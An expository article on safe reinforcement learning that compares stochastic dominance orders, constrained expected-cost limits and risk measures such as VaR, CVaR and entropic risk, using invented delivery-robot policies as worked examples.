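# Stochastic dominance and risk measures for choosing policies in safe reinforcement learning

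## Why average return is not enough to choose a safe policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the *agent*, learns how to act by trial and error. In each situation, or *state*, the agent picks an *action* and receives a number, the *reward*, that scores the step. The action and chance together determine the next state, where the agent picks again. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. One complete run, such as a game or a delivery by a robot, is an *episode*, and the *return* is the total reward the agent collects in it. The goal of safe reinforcement learning is to find policies that do their task without causing serious harm.

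The usual mathematical model is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of the possible states and actions, a reward function, a starting state, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, whatever came before. Many versions add a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the agent receives rewards R₁, R₂ and so on up to R_T, its return is

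Z = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … + γ^(T−1)R_T.

Since the transitions are random, the return Z is random too, and the same policy can earn very different returns on two runs. The standard aim is to find the policy with the highest *expected return*, written E[Z], which is the average return over all episodes the policy could produce, weighted by their probability. This aim is practical because some policy that looks only at the current state always achieves the maximum. However, Godbout and Durand (2025) explain in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that an average weights outcomes only by their probability, so terrible outcomes get no extra weight. They give the example of software that plans a surgical route to an organ. The shortest route may pass close to an artery, and software that chooses it can do well on average over many patients even if it cuts an artery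 in one of them.

### Four policies and their distributions

To compare policies by more than their averages, one needs a way to describe all their possible returns. The *cumulative distribution function* does this. For any level z, it gives the probability that the return is z or less:

F(z) = P(Z ≤ z).

A *quantile* converts a probability into a return. The α-quantile is the smallest return z for which F(z), the probability of a return of at most z, is at least α. If the 5% quantile of a policy is 3, then at least 5% of its episodes return 3 or less, and at most 5% return less than 3.

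The examples from here on use four invented policies for a delivery robot that earns 10 for delivering a parcel on time and 0 for failing to deliver it. Policies A and B both fail occasionally, B less often than A. Policy C takes a slow route that always works and earns 9.5 every time. Under policy D, the robot almost always delivers on time, but in one episode out of a thousand it hits somebody, which the designer has scored at −200.

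| Policy | Possible returns | Mean | 1% quantile | 0.1% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 with probability 0.95, otherwise 0 | 9.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10 with probability 0.97, otherwise 0 | 9.7 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 9.5 for certain | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| D | 10 with probability 0.999, otherwise −200 | 9.79 | 10 | −200 |

D ranks first by average return. The collision lowers D's average by only 0.001 × 200 = 0.2 points, and its near-perfect delivery record more than offsets that loss.

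Over a million episodes, D would collect about 90,000 points more than B, so D is the better choice if the operator can really absorb each of the thousand or so collisions as a loss of 200 points. In *Low stakes alignment*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes when this kind of reasoning holds. Stakes are low when no small number of choices matters much by itself, so that only average behaviour over a long period counts. His formal version requires that the total damage a system can do before its operators retrain it is small compared with everything at stake. A robot that misplaces parcels meets this condition, but one that can kill a pedestrian does not. Nor does a robot that can wreck itself in its first week, because it may never run the million episodes over which the extra points would accumulate.

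D's lead also depends on the collision penalty of −200, which someone had to choose by judgment. At −290, D and B would tie, and at −300, B would lead. Few people could say confidently whether a collision is 20 or 30 times as bad as an on-time parcel is good.

### Utility and risk aversion

To address the complaint that averages ignore severity, economists have long used a *utility function* u, which converts each return into the value that a particular evaluator places on it. The evaluator compares policies by expected utility, E[u(Z)]. Expected return is the case u(z) = z, which is why the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the standard aim of maximizing expected return as an instance of the maximum expected utility principle.

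A utility function is *concave* if each further point of return adds no more utility than the point before it. In symbols, for any two returns a and b and any probability p,

u(pa + (1−p)b) ≥ p·u(a) + (1−p)·u(b).

If an evaluator's utility function is concave, the utility of getting a gamble's average for certain is at least as high as the expected utility of the gamble. The evaluator therefore never prefers the gamble to its own average, which is what *risk aversion* means. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give the example of a sure $900,000 against an even chance of $2,000,000 or nothing. Most people would take the sure sum, even though the gamble has a higher mean of $1,000,000. Square-root utility, which is concave, reproduces this choice because the sure sum has a utility of about 949 and the gamble has an expected utility of about 707.

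Suppose an evaluator values gains at face value but multiplies every loss by a factor k of at least 1. D is then worth 9.99 − 0.2k, while the other three policies keep their means because they never go below zero. A fairly mild aversion to losses is enough to move D out of first place, since it falls behind B once k exceeds 1.45 and behind A and C once k exceeds 2.45. A different risk-averse evaluator, who needs 9.5 points and has no use for more, values C at 9.5, D at about 9.29, B at about 9.22 and A at about 9.03. C now ranks first, and D ranks above B again. Both evaluators have concave utility functions, so risk aversion alone does not determine how the policies rank.

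Skalse and Abate prove that, in general, an ordinary learning algorithm cannot be made cautious just by building a concave utility of the return into the reward. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two reward functions rank all conceivable infinite sequences of states and actions in the same order, then the return under one is the return under the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus a constant. Such a change only alters the units, so new step-by-step rewards cannot produce a curved utility of the old return. The reason is that whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already collected, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action does not include that information.

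The theorem covers all sequences, including those that a given environment makes impossible. In an environment that branches like a tree and never returns to an earlier state, a designer can write a new reward whose return is any function of the old return. Skalse and Abate reply that the designer would need to know the environment in detail, and that the new reward would not produce the same behaviour in other environments. Their reply seems fair, since reinforcement learning is meant for environments that nobody knows in detail beforehand.

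### Capping the expected cost

What most safe reinforcement learning does in practice is to keep harm out of the reward altogether. The designer gives it a separate score, the *cost*, for which lower is better, and sets a budget d. The resulting model is a *constrained Markov decision process*. If C is the total cost of an episode, the task becomes

maximize E[Z] subject to E[C] ≤ d.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a limit on expected total cost as one of the most popular safety constraints and explain why. Expected cost adds up over steps just as expected return does, so an algorithm can subtract λ times the cost from the reward, train on the combined score with ordinary methods, and raise λ whenever the average cost exceeds the limit.

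The overrun, E[C] − d, depends only on the mean of the episode cost C, so a policy can stay within the budget d on average and still far exceed it in some episodes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy with a budget of 25 that has zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, which is within budget, although one episode in ten costs four times the budget. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) notes that a policy that does harm L in 5% of episodes, and none otherwise, passes whenever 0.05L is within the limit. If the harm occurs with probability p instead, the largest harm that passes is d/p, which grows as the harm becomes rarer. With a budget of 25, a policy can do harm of 250 in one episode out of ten, or 25,000 in one out of a thousand, and still pass.

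A cap on expected cost cannot exclude policy D while allowing a policy that makes the robot scuff a wall in one of every five episodes. If a collision is assigned a cost of 200 and a scuff a cost of 1, both policies have an expected cost of 0.2.

A limit on average damage also allows some episodes to go well over that limit. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) describes an environment with two actions, "left", which earns a reward and does one unit of damage, and "right", which ends the episode. If no episode may exceed, say, four units of damage, the best policy goes left four times and then right. If damage only has to average four units, a policy that goes left with probability 0.8 at every step, regardless of its past moves, also meets the requirement. Assuming every left move earns the same reward, both policies have the same expected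 return, so they are equally good under the average constraint. Yet the second policy exceeds four units in about a third of its episodes and eight units in about 13% of them.

Tetteh and Fleming measured how far this happens with trained agents. They ran five standard algorithms on navigation tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated test environments, with a cost budget of 25 per episode, and evaluated each trained policy over 100 episodes. On the one task where they compared all five, only constrained policy optimization, an algorithm built around the expected-cost cap, kept its mean cost within budget, at 19. The worst tenth of its episodes averaged 139. It had also hardly learned the task, with a return of 2.9, while three of the other algorithms had returns of about 25 but exceeded the budget on average. The mean is sometimes less misleading. On a simulated walking task with a speed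 limit, another algorithm trained on expected cost had a mean cost of 2.9, and its worst tenth averaged only 6.1. Most of these results rest on three training runs, with ten episodes from each making up the worst tenth, so the exact ratios are imprecise, although a gap between 19 and 139 is hard to attribute to noise.

An expected-cost cap gives some protection against rare harm. Because costs are never negative, a policy with a mean cost of 25 can reach a cost of 100 in at most a quarter of its episodes. Wachi and colleagues use a similar argument, in which the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is no greater than the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states. Capping that expected number at 0.01 therefore ensures that at most 1% of episodes enter an unsafe state. However, *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a constraint on a suitable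 cost can imply a limit on probability without being equivalent to one. For example, a policy that enters an unsafe state in one of every 200 episodes and stays unsafe for ten steps has an expected count of 0.05, which violates the cap even though its failure probability is only 0.005.

A designer can instead limit the probability of harm, but this does not limit its severity. D passes a 1% limit whether its collision scores −200 or −200,000. The strictest alternative that Wachi and colleagues list requires every episode to stay within budget with probability 1. That would exclude D, but it would also exclude every policy in environments where no behaviour is perfectly safe, such as most roads and hospitals.

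### Chance and ignorance

So far the probabilities have been given, but in practice someone has to estimate them, which adds a different kind of uncertainty. D's one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision is *aleatoric* uncertainty, or randomness in what happens. It comes from random rewards, random transitions and, as *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) points out, the policy itself if it picks actions at random. *Epistemic* uncertainty is ignorance of the environment. *EUBRL* (2025) represents it as a belief, a probability distribution over unknown quantities such as the transition probabilities. More data can in principle narrow this distribution.

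A policy's risk and a tester's ignorance of that risk are easy to confuse because both can lead to an unexpected bad outcome. Suppose policy D has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision in each episode, and a tester runs it for 1,000 episodes. The chance that no collision occurs is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and in that case the tester sees a return of 10 in every episode. Further testing would give the tester a better estimate of the risk, but the pedestrian would still face the same risk in each episode.

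A method that addresses one kind of uncertainty can miss the other. Hou and colleagues train five networks to predict future cost, each on a different random sample of the data, and discourage actions on which the networks disagree. They note that this disagreement reflects the data and the training, not the randomness of outcomes. All five networks could correctly predict that D has an expected cost of 0.2, but their agreement would not show how much D's cost varies.

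We assume for now that everyone knows the four distributions exactly, so evaluators can disagree only about which policy they prefer. Estimating the distributions is a separate problem. Hardly anyone would dispute that B is better than A, since it has the same possible returns and a higher chance of the good one. Choosing between B and C is harder, because C gives up 0.2 points of average return for complete certainty. D has the highest mean and the rarest failures, but also by far the worst outcome. Which of these facts should determine the choice, and are there comparisons on which every sensible evaluator would agree, whatever their utility function?

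## First-order and second-order stochastic dominance

Economists call such comparisons *stochastic dominance*. One return distribution stochastically dominates another if every evaluator in some broad class rates it at least as high. First-order stochastic dominance (FSD) requires agreement among all evaluators who prefer more return to less. Second-order stochastic dominance (SSD) requires agreement only among those who are also not risk-seeking. Because SSD requires agreement among fewer evaluators, it ranks every pair of policies that FSD ranks, in the same order, and also some pairs that FSD does not. Neither ranks all pairs. Dominance is *strict* if the two distributions are not identical.

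Economists looked for ways to compare gambles by their distributions alone because nobody can observe another person's utility function (HET Website, *Riskiness*). Quirk and Saposnik (1962), in *Admissibility and Measurable Utility Functions*, connected the first-order comparison with increasing utility functions. Hadar and Russell (1969), in *Rules for ordering uncertain prospects*, and Hanoch and Levy (1969), in *The Efficiency Analysis of Choices Involving Risk*, then set out both orders. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, worked out what it means for one gamble to be riskier than another with the same mean. These last three pairs worked independently. Much of the mathematics is older. The survey *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility* dates the first uses of dominance to 1932, and HET Website traces the central proof in Rothschild and Stiglitz's paper to Hardy,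 Littlewood and Pólya in the 1930s.

### First-order dominance

Let X and Y be the returns of two policies, with distribution functions F_X and F_Y, and write q(p) for the p-quantile. X dominates Y at first order if any one of these conditions holds, in which case all of them do:

- F_X(z) ≤ F_Y(z) for every z, so X is never more likely than Y to come out at z or below.
- q_X(p) ≥ q_Y(p) for every p between 0 and 1.
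- E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)] for every utility function u that never decreases.

The quantile q_X(p) is the return at which F_X reaches height p, so if F_X lies below F_Y, then q_X(p) is at least as high as q_Y(p) for every p between 0 and 1. Suppose we draw p uniformly at random from that range and give one policy the return q_X(p) and the other q_Y(p). Each return has exactly the distribution of its policy, and the return for X is at least as high on every draw. Anyone who prefers more to less therefore gets at least as much utility from X on every draw, and so also on average.

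We can get from utilities back to distribution functions with an evaluator who assigns utility 1 to any return above z and 0 to all others. This evaluator's expected utility is 1 − F(z). If F_X(z) is greater than F_Y(z) at even one z, the evaluator with that threshold prefers Y, so X does not dominate Y.

Among the four delivery robots, B dominates A at first order. The chance of a return below 10 is 3% for B and 5% for A, and the two distribution functions agree everywhere else. At quantile levels p between 3% and 5%, B earns 10 and A earns 0, and they tie at all other levels. B can still do worse than A in an individual episode. If the two robots run independently, A delivers while B fails in 0.95 × 0.03, or 2.85%, of paired runs.

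C does not dominate A at first order, because A has a 95% chance of returning 10 and C has none. An evaluator who cares only about on-time delivery would choose A. A does not dominate C either, because A sometimes returns 0. FSD requires agreement among all evaluators who never prefer a lower return, including gamblers and people with all-or-nothing tastes, so it leaves many pairs unranked.

### Second-order dominance

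SSD excludes the gamblers by admitting only utility functions that are concave as well as never decreasing. The simplest of these belong to people who need t points and have no use for more, like the evaluator in the delivery example who needed 9.5. Their utility is min(z, t), and their expected utility is t minus the *average shortfall* below t,

S(t) = E[max(t − Z, 0)],

where an episode that reaches the target counts as a shortfall of zero. (Some authors call S(t) the "expected shortfall", but that name more often means conditional value-at-risk.) S(t) is also the area under the distribution function to the left of t:

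S(t) = ∫_{−∞}^{t} F(z) dz.

The two expressions agree because an episode with a return Z below t adds to F(z) at every level z between Z and t, an interval of length t − Z.

Ogryczak and Ruszczyński, in *Dual Stochastic Dominance and Related Mean-Risk Models*, use these integrated distribution functions to define SSD. X dominates Y at second order if S_X(t) ≤ S_Y(t) for every target t. With a target of 9, robot A falls short by 0.45 points on average and C never falls short. With a target of 10, both fall short by 0.5 points on average. C's average shortfall is no larger than A's at any target, so C dominates A at second order.

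It may seem odd that agreement among people with fixed targets is enough to guarantee agreement among all risk-averse people. The reason is that every increasing concave utility function is a weighted mixture of such targets. For a smooth utility function and returns between a and b, HET Website uses integration by parts to derive

E[u(X)] − E[u(Y)] = ∫_a^b u′(z) [F_Y(z) − F_X(z)] dz.

This gives another proof of the first-order result, since u′ is never negative. A second integration by parts gives

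E[u(X)] − E[u(Y)] = u′(b) (E[X] − E[Y]) + ∫_a^b (−u″(t)) [S_Y(t) − S_X(t)] dt.

Here −u″(t) is the weight that the evaluator puts on the target t, and it is never negative because u is concave. If X has the smaller average shortfall at every target, the integral cannot be negative. The average shortfall below b, the highest possible return, is b minus the mean, so X also has at least as high a mean as Y, and the term in front of the integral cannot be negative either. Conversely, if X has the larger average shortfall at some target t, the person who needs exactly t points prefers Y.

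SSD also has a form in terms of quantiles. Let

L(α) = ∫_0^α q(p) dp,

which adds up the outcomes in the worst fraction α of the distribution, weighted by probability. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński prove that X dominates Y at second order exactly when L_X(α) ≥ L_Y(α) for every α from 0 to 1. Their proof rests on the fact that S and L determine each other:

S(t) = max over α of [αt − L(α)], and L(α) = max over t of [αt − S(t)].

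The formula for S holds because αt − L(α) is the total amount by which the worst fraction α of outcomes falls below t. As α increases, this total grows while the added outcomes are below t and shrinks afterwards. Its maximum is therefore the total shortfall of the outcomes that miss the target, which is S(t). The formula for L holds for a similar reason. As t increases, the bracket αt − S(t) can rise only until F(t) reaches α, where it equals the total of the worst fraction α of outcomes. If S_X is no higher than S_Y at any target, every bracket in the formula for L is at least as high for X as for Y, and so is the maximum. The formula for S gives the converse in the same way.

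Dividing L(α) by α turns the total into an average, namely the average outcome within the worst fraction α. This is the *conditional value-at-risk*, or CVaR, at level α. Therefore X dominates Y at second order if and only if

CVaR_α(X) ≥ CVaR_α(Y) for every α with 0 < α ≤ 1.

At α = 1 the comparison is between the two means. *Stochastically Dominant Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Martin, Lyskawinski and colleagues, 2020) uses SSD to choose between an agent's actions because comparing them at all levels avoids having to pick α. Earlier work on CVaR in reinforcement learning had left open how to pick it, and the paper points out that the best level could vary from one part of the environment to another. However, SSD may not rank either action above the other.

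### Spreading a distribution without moving its mean

Rothschild and Stiglitz considered four reasons for calling Y riskier than X when both have the same mean: Y is X plus noise, every risk-averse person prefers X, Y has more weight in its tails, or Y has greater variance. They showed that the first three lead to the same definition of risk and that variance leads to a different one.

Their formal version of tail weight is the *mean-preserving spread*, which moves probability from the middle of a distribution outwards in both directions without changing the mean. Robot A is a mean-preserving spread of robot C. C always returns 9.5, and moving 95% of that probability up by 0.5 and the other 5% down by 9.5 gives A's distribution. The mean stays the same because 0.95 × 0.5 and 0.05 × 9.5 both equal 0.475. A's return is therefore 9.5 plus noise that averages zero. Nobody with a concave utility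 function can gain from the added noise, because each point of upward shift adds no more utility than each point of downward shift removes.

For distributions with equal means and finitely many outcomes, X dominates Y at second order exactly when a sequence of mean-preserving spreads leads from X to Y. In the discrete case, Rothschild and Stiglitz defined a single spread as a change at four points, in which two middle outcomes lose probability and two outer ones gain it. Such a spread cannot start from robot C, which has only one outcome to take probability from. Rasmusen and Petrakis (1992) proposed a three-point definition, in which one middle outcome loses probability to one lower and one higher outcome, and the theorem holds under this definition. *On Rothschild-Stiglitz's Characterization of Increasing Risk* (Abe, 2024) recounts that Rasmusen and Petrakis and another group found a mistake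 in the original proof but still believed the four-point theorem, which Deb and Seo disproved in 2011. Abe proves the three-point version directly, building the sequence step by step and using only outcomes that appear in at least one of the two distributions.

A related result covers all of SSD, including cases where the means differ. *A new characterization of second-order stochastic dominance* (Guan, Huang and Wang, 2024) describes the classic version, due to Strassen and to Rothschild and Stiglitz. X dominates Y exactly when Y has the same distribution as W + N, where W is distributed like X and N averages zero or less at every value of W. The worse distribution is therefore the better one with noise added and perhaps some return subtracted.

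Guan and colleagues show that a weaker condition is enough: N averages zero or less over the cases where W is at or below any given level. Suppose W is 0 or 10 with equal probability, and N lowers the bad outcome to −2 and raises the good one to 12. The classic condition fails because N averages +2 when W is 10. The weaker condition holds because N averages −2 over the bad cases and zero overall. Every risk-averse evaluator therefore rates W at least as high as W + N, so a bonus in good episodes cannot make up for an equally likely loss of the same size in bad ones.

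Variance can be misleading because it treats deviations above and below the mean alike. In another invented example, policy G returns 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 0, while policy H returns 8 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 18. Both have a mean of 9 and a variance of 9, yet H never returns less than 8. Someone who gets no benefit from points above 8 values H at 8 and G at 7.2, while someone who gets no benefit from points above 10 values G at 9 and H at 8.2. Both people are risk-averse and they prefer different policies, so neither policy dominates the other at second order.

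Rothschild and Stiglitz point out that a risk-averse person may even prefer the option with more variance at the same mean. If H's outcomes were 7.9 and 18.9, its mean would still be 9 and its variance would rise to about 10.9, but the person who needs 8 points would still prefer it to G. For normal distributions, however, Guan and colleagues note that X dominates Y at second order exactly when X has at least as high a mean and no more variance. A policy like D, with its single rare and enormous loss, has a distribution that is far from normal.

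### What third order adds

*Third-order* stochastic dominance can rank G and H. Pichler (2024) explains in *Higher order measures of risk and stochastic dominance* that each higher order comes from integrating once more. At third order, this means comparing the average *squared* shortfall, E[max(t − Z, 0)²], at every target t, so one large miss counts more than several small ones with the same total. At a target of 10, the average squared shortfall is 10 for G and 3.6 for H. The two are equal at every target from 18 upwards, and G's is never lower than H's, so H dominates G at third order.

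The gain comes from considering only evaluators whose concave utility functions curve less, or at least no more, as returns rise. These evaluators mind a given spread less when it occurs among high returns. Third order excludes the person who needs exactly 10 points, because that person's utility function is straight below 10 and then bends abruptly. It is hard to say whether this exclusion is reasonable for a robot, since a safety requirement may well involve a hard threshold of this kind.

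### Two necessary conditions

If X dominates Y at second order, X must have at least as high a mean and at least as high a worst outcome. The condition on the mean follows because u(z) = z is increasing and weakly concave, as the definition requires, so the evaluators who must agree include one who looks only at the average.

For the worst outcome, suppose X's worst possible return were lower than Y's, and pick a target t between the two. Y always reaches t, so its average shortfall is zero. X misses t with positive probability, so its average shortfall is greater than zero. The person who needs t points therefore prefers Y, and X cannot dominate Y. Both conditions also hold for FSD, since FSD implies SSD.

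Meeting both conditions does not establish dominance. A robot that fails and earns 0 in 10% of its episodes, and earns 11 in the rest, has a mean of 9.9 and a worst outcome of 0, compared with 9.5 and 0 for A. It does not dominate A, because its worst 10% of episodes average 0, while A's average 5.

The conditions settle most comparisons among the four robots. The table gives each robot's CVaR, the average return in the worst fraction α of its episodes.

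| Policy | α = 0.1% | α = 1% | α = 5% | α = 10% | α = 60% | α = 100% (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 9.17 | 9.5 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 9.5 | 9.7 |
| C | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| D | −200 | −11 | 5.8 | 7.9 | 9.65 | 9.79 |

B is at least as good as A in every column because it dominates A at first order. C is also at least as good as A in every column and has the same mean. A guaranteed return of 9.5 dominates, at second order, every policy with a mean of 9.5 or less, because under a concave utility function the expected utility of a gamble is never higher than the utility of its mean.

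In each of the remaining four pairs, the policy with the higher mean has the lower worst outcome, so neither dominates the other. B has a higher mean than C but can return 0. C has the higher CVaR for α below 60%, the two tie at 60%, and B has the higher CVaR above that. D has a higher mean than A, B and C but can return −200. A has a higher CVaR than D for α below about 2.1%, and a lower one above that.

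Dominance therefore removes only A. B, C and D are all *undominated*, meaning that no other available policy strictly dominates them. D, under which the robot occasionally hits people, can't be eliminated however bad its collisions are, because it has the highest mean of the four. A person who looks only at averages belongs to the class and would object to replacing D with any of the others, and one objection is enough to prevent dominance.

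### Checking two lists of returns

The comparisons so far require checking infinitely many targets or levels. For two lists of returns of equal length, Martin and colleagues give a finite test, which sorts each list from worst to best and compares the running totals. X dominates Y at second order exactly when, for every j, the j worst returns of X add up to at least as much as the j worst returns of Y. The test works because, with N equally likely returns, the sum of the j worst divided by N is L(j/N), and L is a straight line between these points. The test for FSD compares the sorted returns rank by rank, without adding them up.

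Suppose that policy X returns 8, 4, 9, 6 and 7 in five episodes, and policy Y returns 10, 2, 7, 5 and 9.

| Rank from worst | X | Y | Running total of X | Running total of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 10 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 17 | 14 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 | 25 | 23 |
| 5 | 9 | 10 | 34 | 33 |

Every running total is higher for X, so X's list dominates Y's at second order. It does not dominate at first order, because Y has the higher returns at ranks 4 and 5. If Y's best episode had returned 12 instead of 10, Y's final total would have been 35, and X's list would not have dominated at second order either, even with Y's four worst episodes unchanged.

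When the lists have different lengths or the outcomes have unequal probabilities, one can compare average shortfalls. For a distribution with finitely many outcomes, the graph of S(t) is made of straight pieces that meet only at those outcomes. Abe notes that it is therefore enough to compare S at the outcomes that either distribution can produce. Pichler finds that for SSD the targets that need checking depend only on the distribution that would be dominated. To confirm that C dominates A, it is enough to check the targets 0 and 10. At 0 neither robot falls short, and at 10 both fall short by 0.5 on average. Between these targets the graph of S for A is a straight line. The graph for C starts and ends on that line, and because S never curves downwards, it cannot rise above the line in between.

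These tests are exact for the lists or distributions being compared. With only five episodes per policy, though, the order could easily be due to sampling error, and one more episode in which X returned −50 would overturn it.

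## Conditional value-at-risk and other single measures of risk

Dominance rules out only A among the four delivery robots, so an operator who must deploy one still has to choose among B, C and D. A *risk measure* turns each return distribution into a single number, so it ranks every pair of policies, apart from ties. An algorithm can search for the policy with the highest number, and a regulator can require a minimum.

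In *Risk Measures or Measures that Describe Risk?*, Freddy Delbaen, who helped found the modern theory of risk measures, recalls critics objecting that one number cannot represent risk. He replies that people need such a theory anyway because they have to make decisions. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, gives a more technical reason, which is that nobody can maximize a random quantity or set a limit on it without first reducing it to a number. He also argues that objectives and constraints should be treated the same way, since "maximize the return" means the same as "find the highest level t that the return can meet". The average is still the usual objective, even though few people would accept it as a safety constraint on a building.

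Writers on finance usually measure losses. The formulas below reverse the sign of those losses, so a higher score is better and a "95% level" becomes the worst 5% of outcomes.

### Value-at-risk

*Value-at-risk* at level α is the α-quantile of the return:

VaR_α(Z) = min{z : F(z) ≥ α}.

Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, explain value-at-risk (VaR) with a farmer who fears a poor harvest. The farmer can ask how likely the harvest is to fall below two tons, or what harvest to count on with 90% confidence. The second answer is the VaR at 10%.

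At 5%, VaR is 0 for A, 10 for B, 9.5 for C and 10 for D. B and D tie for first because both go wrong in fewer than 5% of episodes. Like a limit on the probability of harm, VaR does not depend on how bad the outcomes below the quantile are. VaR can also jump when α changes slightly. For example, B's VaR is 0 at any level up to 3% and 10 at any higher level.

### Three forms of conditional value-at-risk

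*Conditional value-at-risk*, which equals L(α)/α in the earlier notation, averages the whole tail instead of reading off its border. The calculation needs some care when a policy has only a few possible returns, because the border of the tail can fall inside a block of equal outcomes. D's worst 5% consists of all its collisions, which make up 0.1% of episodes, and enough on-time deliveries to supply the other 4.9%. Its CVaR is therefore

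(0.001 × (−200) + 0.049 × 10) / 0.05 = 5.8.

Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, split blocks in this way and warn against two shortcuts. The first, averaging every return at or below the VaR, would give D a score of 9.79, which is its mean, because D never returns more than 10. The second, averaging only the returns strictly below the VaR, would give −200.

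CVaR at 5% therefore ranks D above A and B, while CVaR at 1% ranks it below both, with a value of −11. For any α of at least 0.1%, D's CVaR is 10 − 0.21/α, which equals 0 at α = 2.1%. A and B also score 0 at that level, and D scores higher than both at every level above it. C ranks first until α reaches 42%, so the choice of α matters most to an operator who cannot use the slow route.

A second form of CVaR comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*. For returns it reads

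CVaR_α(Z) = max over t of { t − (1/α) E[max(t − Z, 0)] }.

The expectation is the average shortfall S(t), so this is the earlier formula for L(α) divided by α. The maximum occurs where F(t) reaches α, so the VaR is a value of t that attains it. For D at 5%, t = 10 gives 10 − 0.21/0.05 = 5.8, while t = 9 gives 4.82 and t = 11 gives −13.2.

With this form, an algorithm doesn't need to find the quantile first. It can replace the expectation with an average over sampled episodes and adjust t and the decision together. For a portfolio, whose return is a weighted sum of the returns on its parts, Rockafellar and Uryasev turn the search into a linear program, which computers can solve reliably. The formula still holds in reinforcement learning, but a policy's return seldom depends on its parameters so simply, so a search may stop at a policy that is better than similar policies but not necessarily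 the best overall.

The third form, known as the *dual*, involves an imaginary adversary who tampers with the probabilities:

CVaR_α(Z) = min over ξ of E[ξZ], where 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1.

The adversary multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor ξ. No factor may exceed 1/α, and the new probabilities must add up to 1. CVaR is the lowest mean the adversary can produce. At α = 5%, the largest factor is 20. The adversary can raise D's chance of a collision from 0.1% to 2%, which gives a mean of 0.02 × (−200) + 0.98 × 10 = 5.8. For B, it can raise the chance of failure from 3% to 60%, which gives a mean of 4. At α = 1%, the largest factor is 100. D's chance of a collision rises to 10% and its mean falls to −11, while B's chance of failure rises to 100% and its mean falls to 0.

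The dual form gives α a second meaning. If a tester has underestimated the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 20, a policy's CVaR at 5% is a lower bound on its true mean. But Godbout and Durand point out that multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero. If the tester's model of D leaves out collisions, D's CVaR is 10 at every α.

### Variance, weighted quantiles and exponential penalties

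*Mean-variance* scores subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean:

E[Z] − λ·Var(Z).

Measures based only on the mean and variance ignore everything else about the distribution, including whether the variation comes from good or bad surprises. This is enough for normal distributions. Rockafellar and Uryasev show that VaR and CVaR are then each the mean minus a fixed number of standard deviations, so ranking by variance, VaR or CVaR gives the same best portfolio among those with equal means. For D, whose standard deviation is about 6.6, the normal formula would put CVaR at −3.9 for the worst 5% and −12.6 for the worst 0.1%. The true values are 5.8 and −200, so the formula overstates the risk in the moderate tail and greatly understates it in the extreme one.

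A *spectral risk measure* is a weighted average of all the quantiles:

M_φ(Z) = ∫_0^1 φ(p) q(p) dp.

The weights φ(p) are never negative, integrate to 1, and never fall as outcomes get worse. CVaR sets φ to 1/α on the worst fraction α of outcomes and to zero elsewhere, so it ignores how well a policy does in the rest of its episodes. A designer who cares about those episodes too can, for example, average the mean with CVaR at 1%, which gives every outcome some weight. The designer then has to justify a whole weighting function.

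The *entropic risk measure* uses exponential utility. Its formula is

Ent_β(Z) = −(1/β) log E[e^(−βZ)], with β > 0.

The entropic risk score is the certain return that an evaluator with utility −e^(−βz) would accept in place of the uncertain one. It is close to the mean when β is very small and close to the worst possible return when β is very large. Sadana, Delage and Georghiou (2024), in *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization*, note that it also responds to features of the distribution beyond mean and variance, such as a long tail on one side. Every outcome affects the score, though better outcomes count for very little when β is large. The score is useful for planning because it can be optimized step by step, much like the mean.

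Marthe and colleagues concede that β is hard to interpret and to set. D ranks first of the four robots with a score of 9.77 when β = 0.001, but last with 9.29 when β = 0.01. A designer would find little in the description of a delivery job to help choose β, and the right value changes with the units. If the designer recorded every return in tenths of a point, β = 0.001 would also put D last.

*Entropic value-at-risk*, or EVaR, replaces β with a risk level:

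EVaR_α(Z) = sup over β > 0 of { Ent_β(Z) + (1/β) log α }.

Since log α is negative, the second term is a penalty that shrinks as β grows, and EVaR is the highest total over all values of β. At a given α, EVaR is never above CVaR, which is never above VaR. Marthe and colleagues therefore optimize EVaR as a substitute for the other two. This works best when extreme outcomes are very unlikely and returns take many different values. It works badly for D, which has an EVaR of −102 and a CVaR of 5.8 at the 5% level. When α is no larger than the probability of the worst outcome, both EVaR and CVaR depend only on that outcome.

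| Score | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR, 5% | 0 | 10 | 9.5 | 10 |
| CVaR, 5% | 0 | 4 | 9.5 | 5.8 |
| CVaR, 1% | 0 | 0 | 9.5 | −11 |
| Half mean, half CVaR at 1% | 4.75 | 4.85 | 9.5 | −0.6 |
| Mean minus 0.1 × variance | 9.03 | 9.41 | 9.5 | 5.38 |
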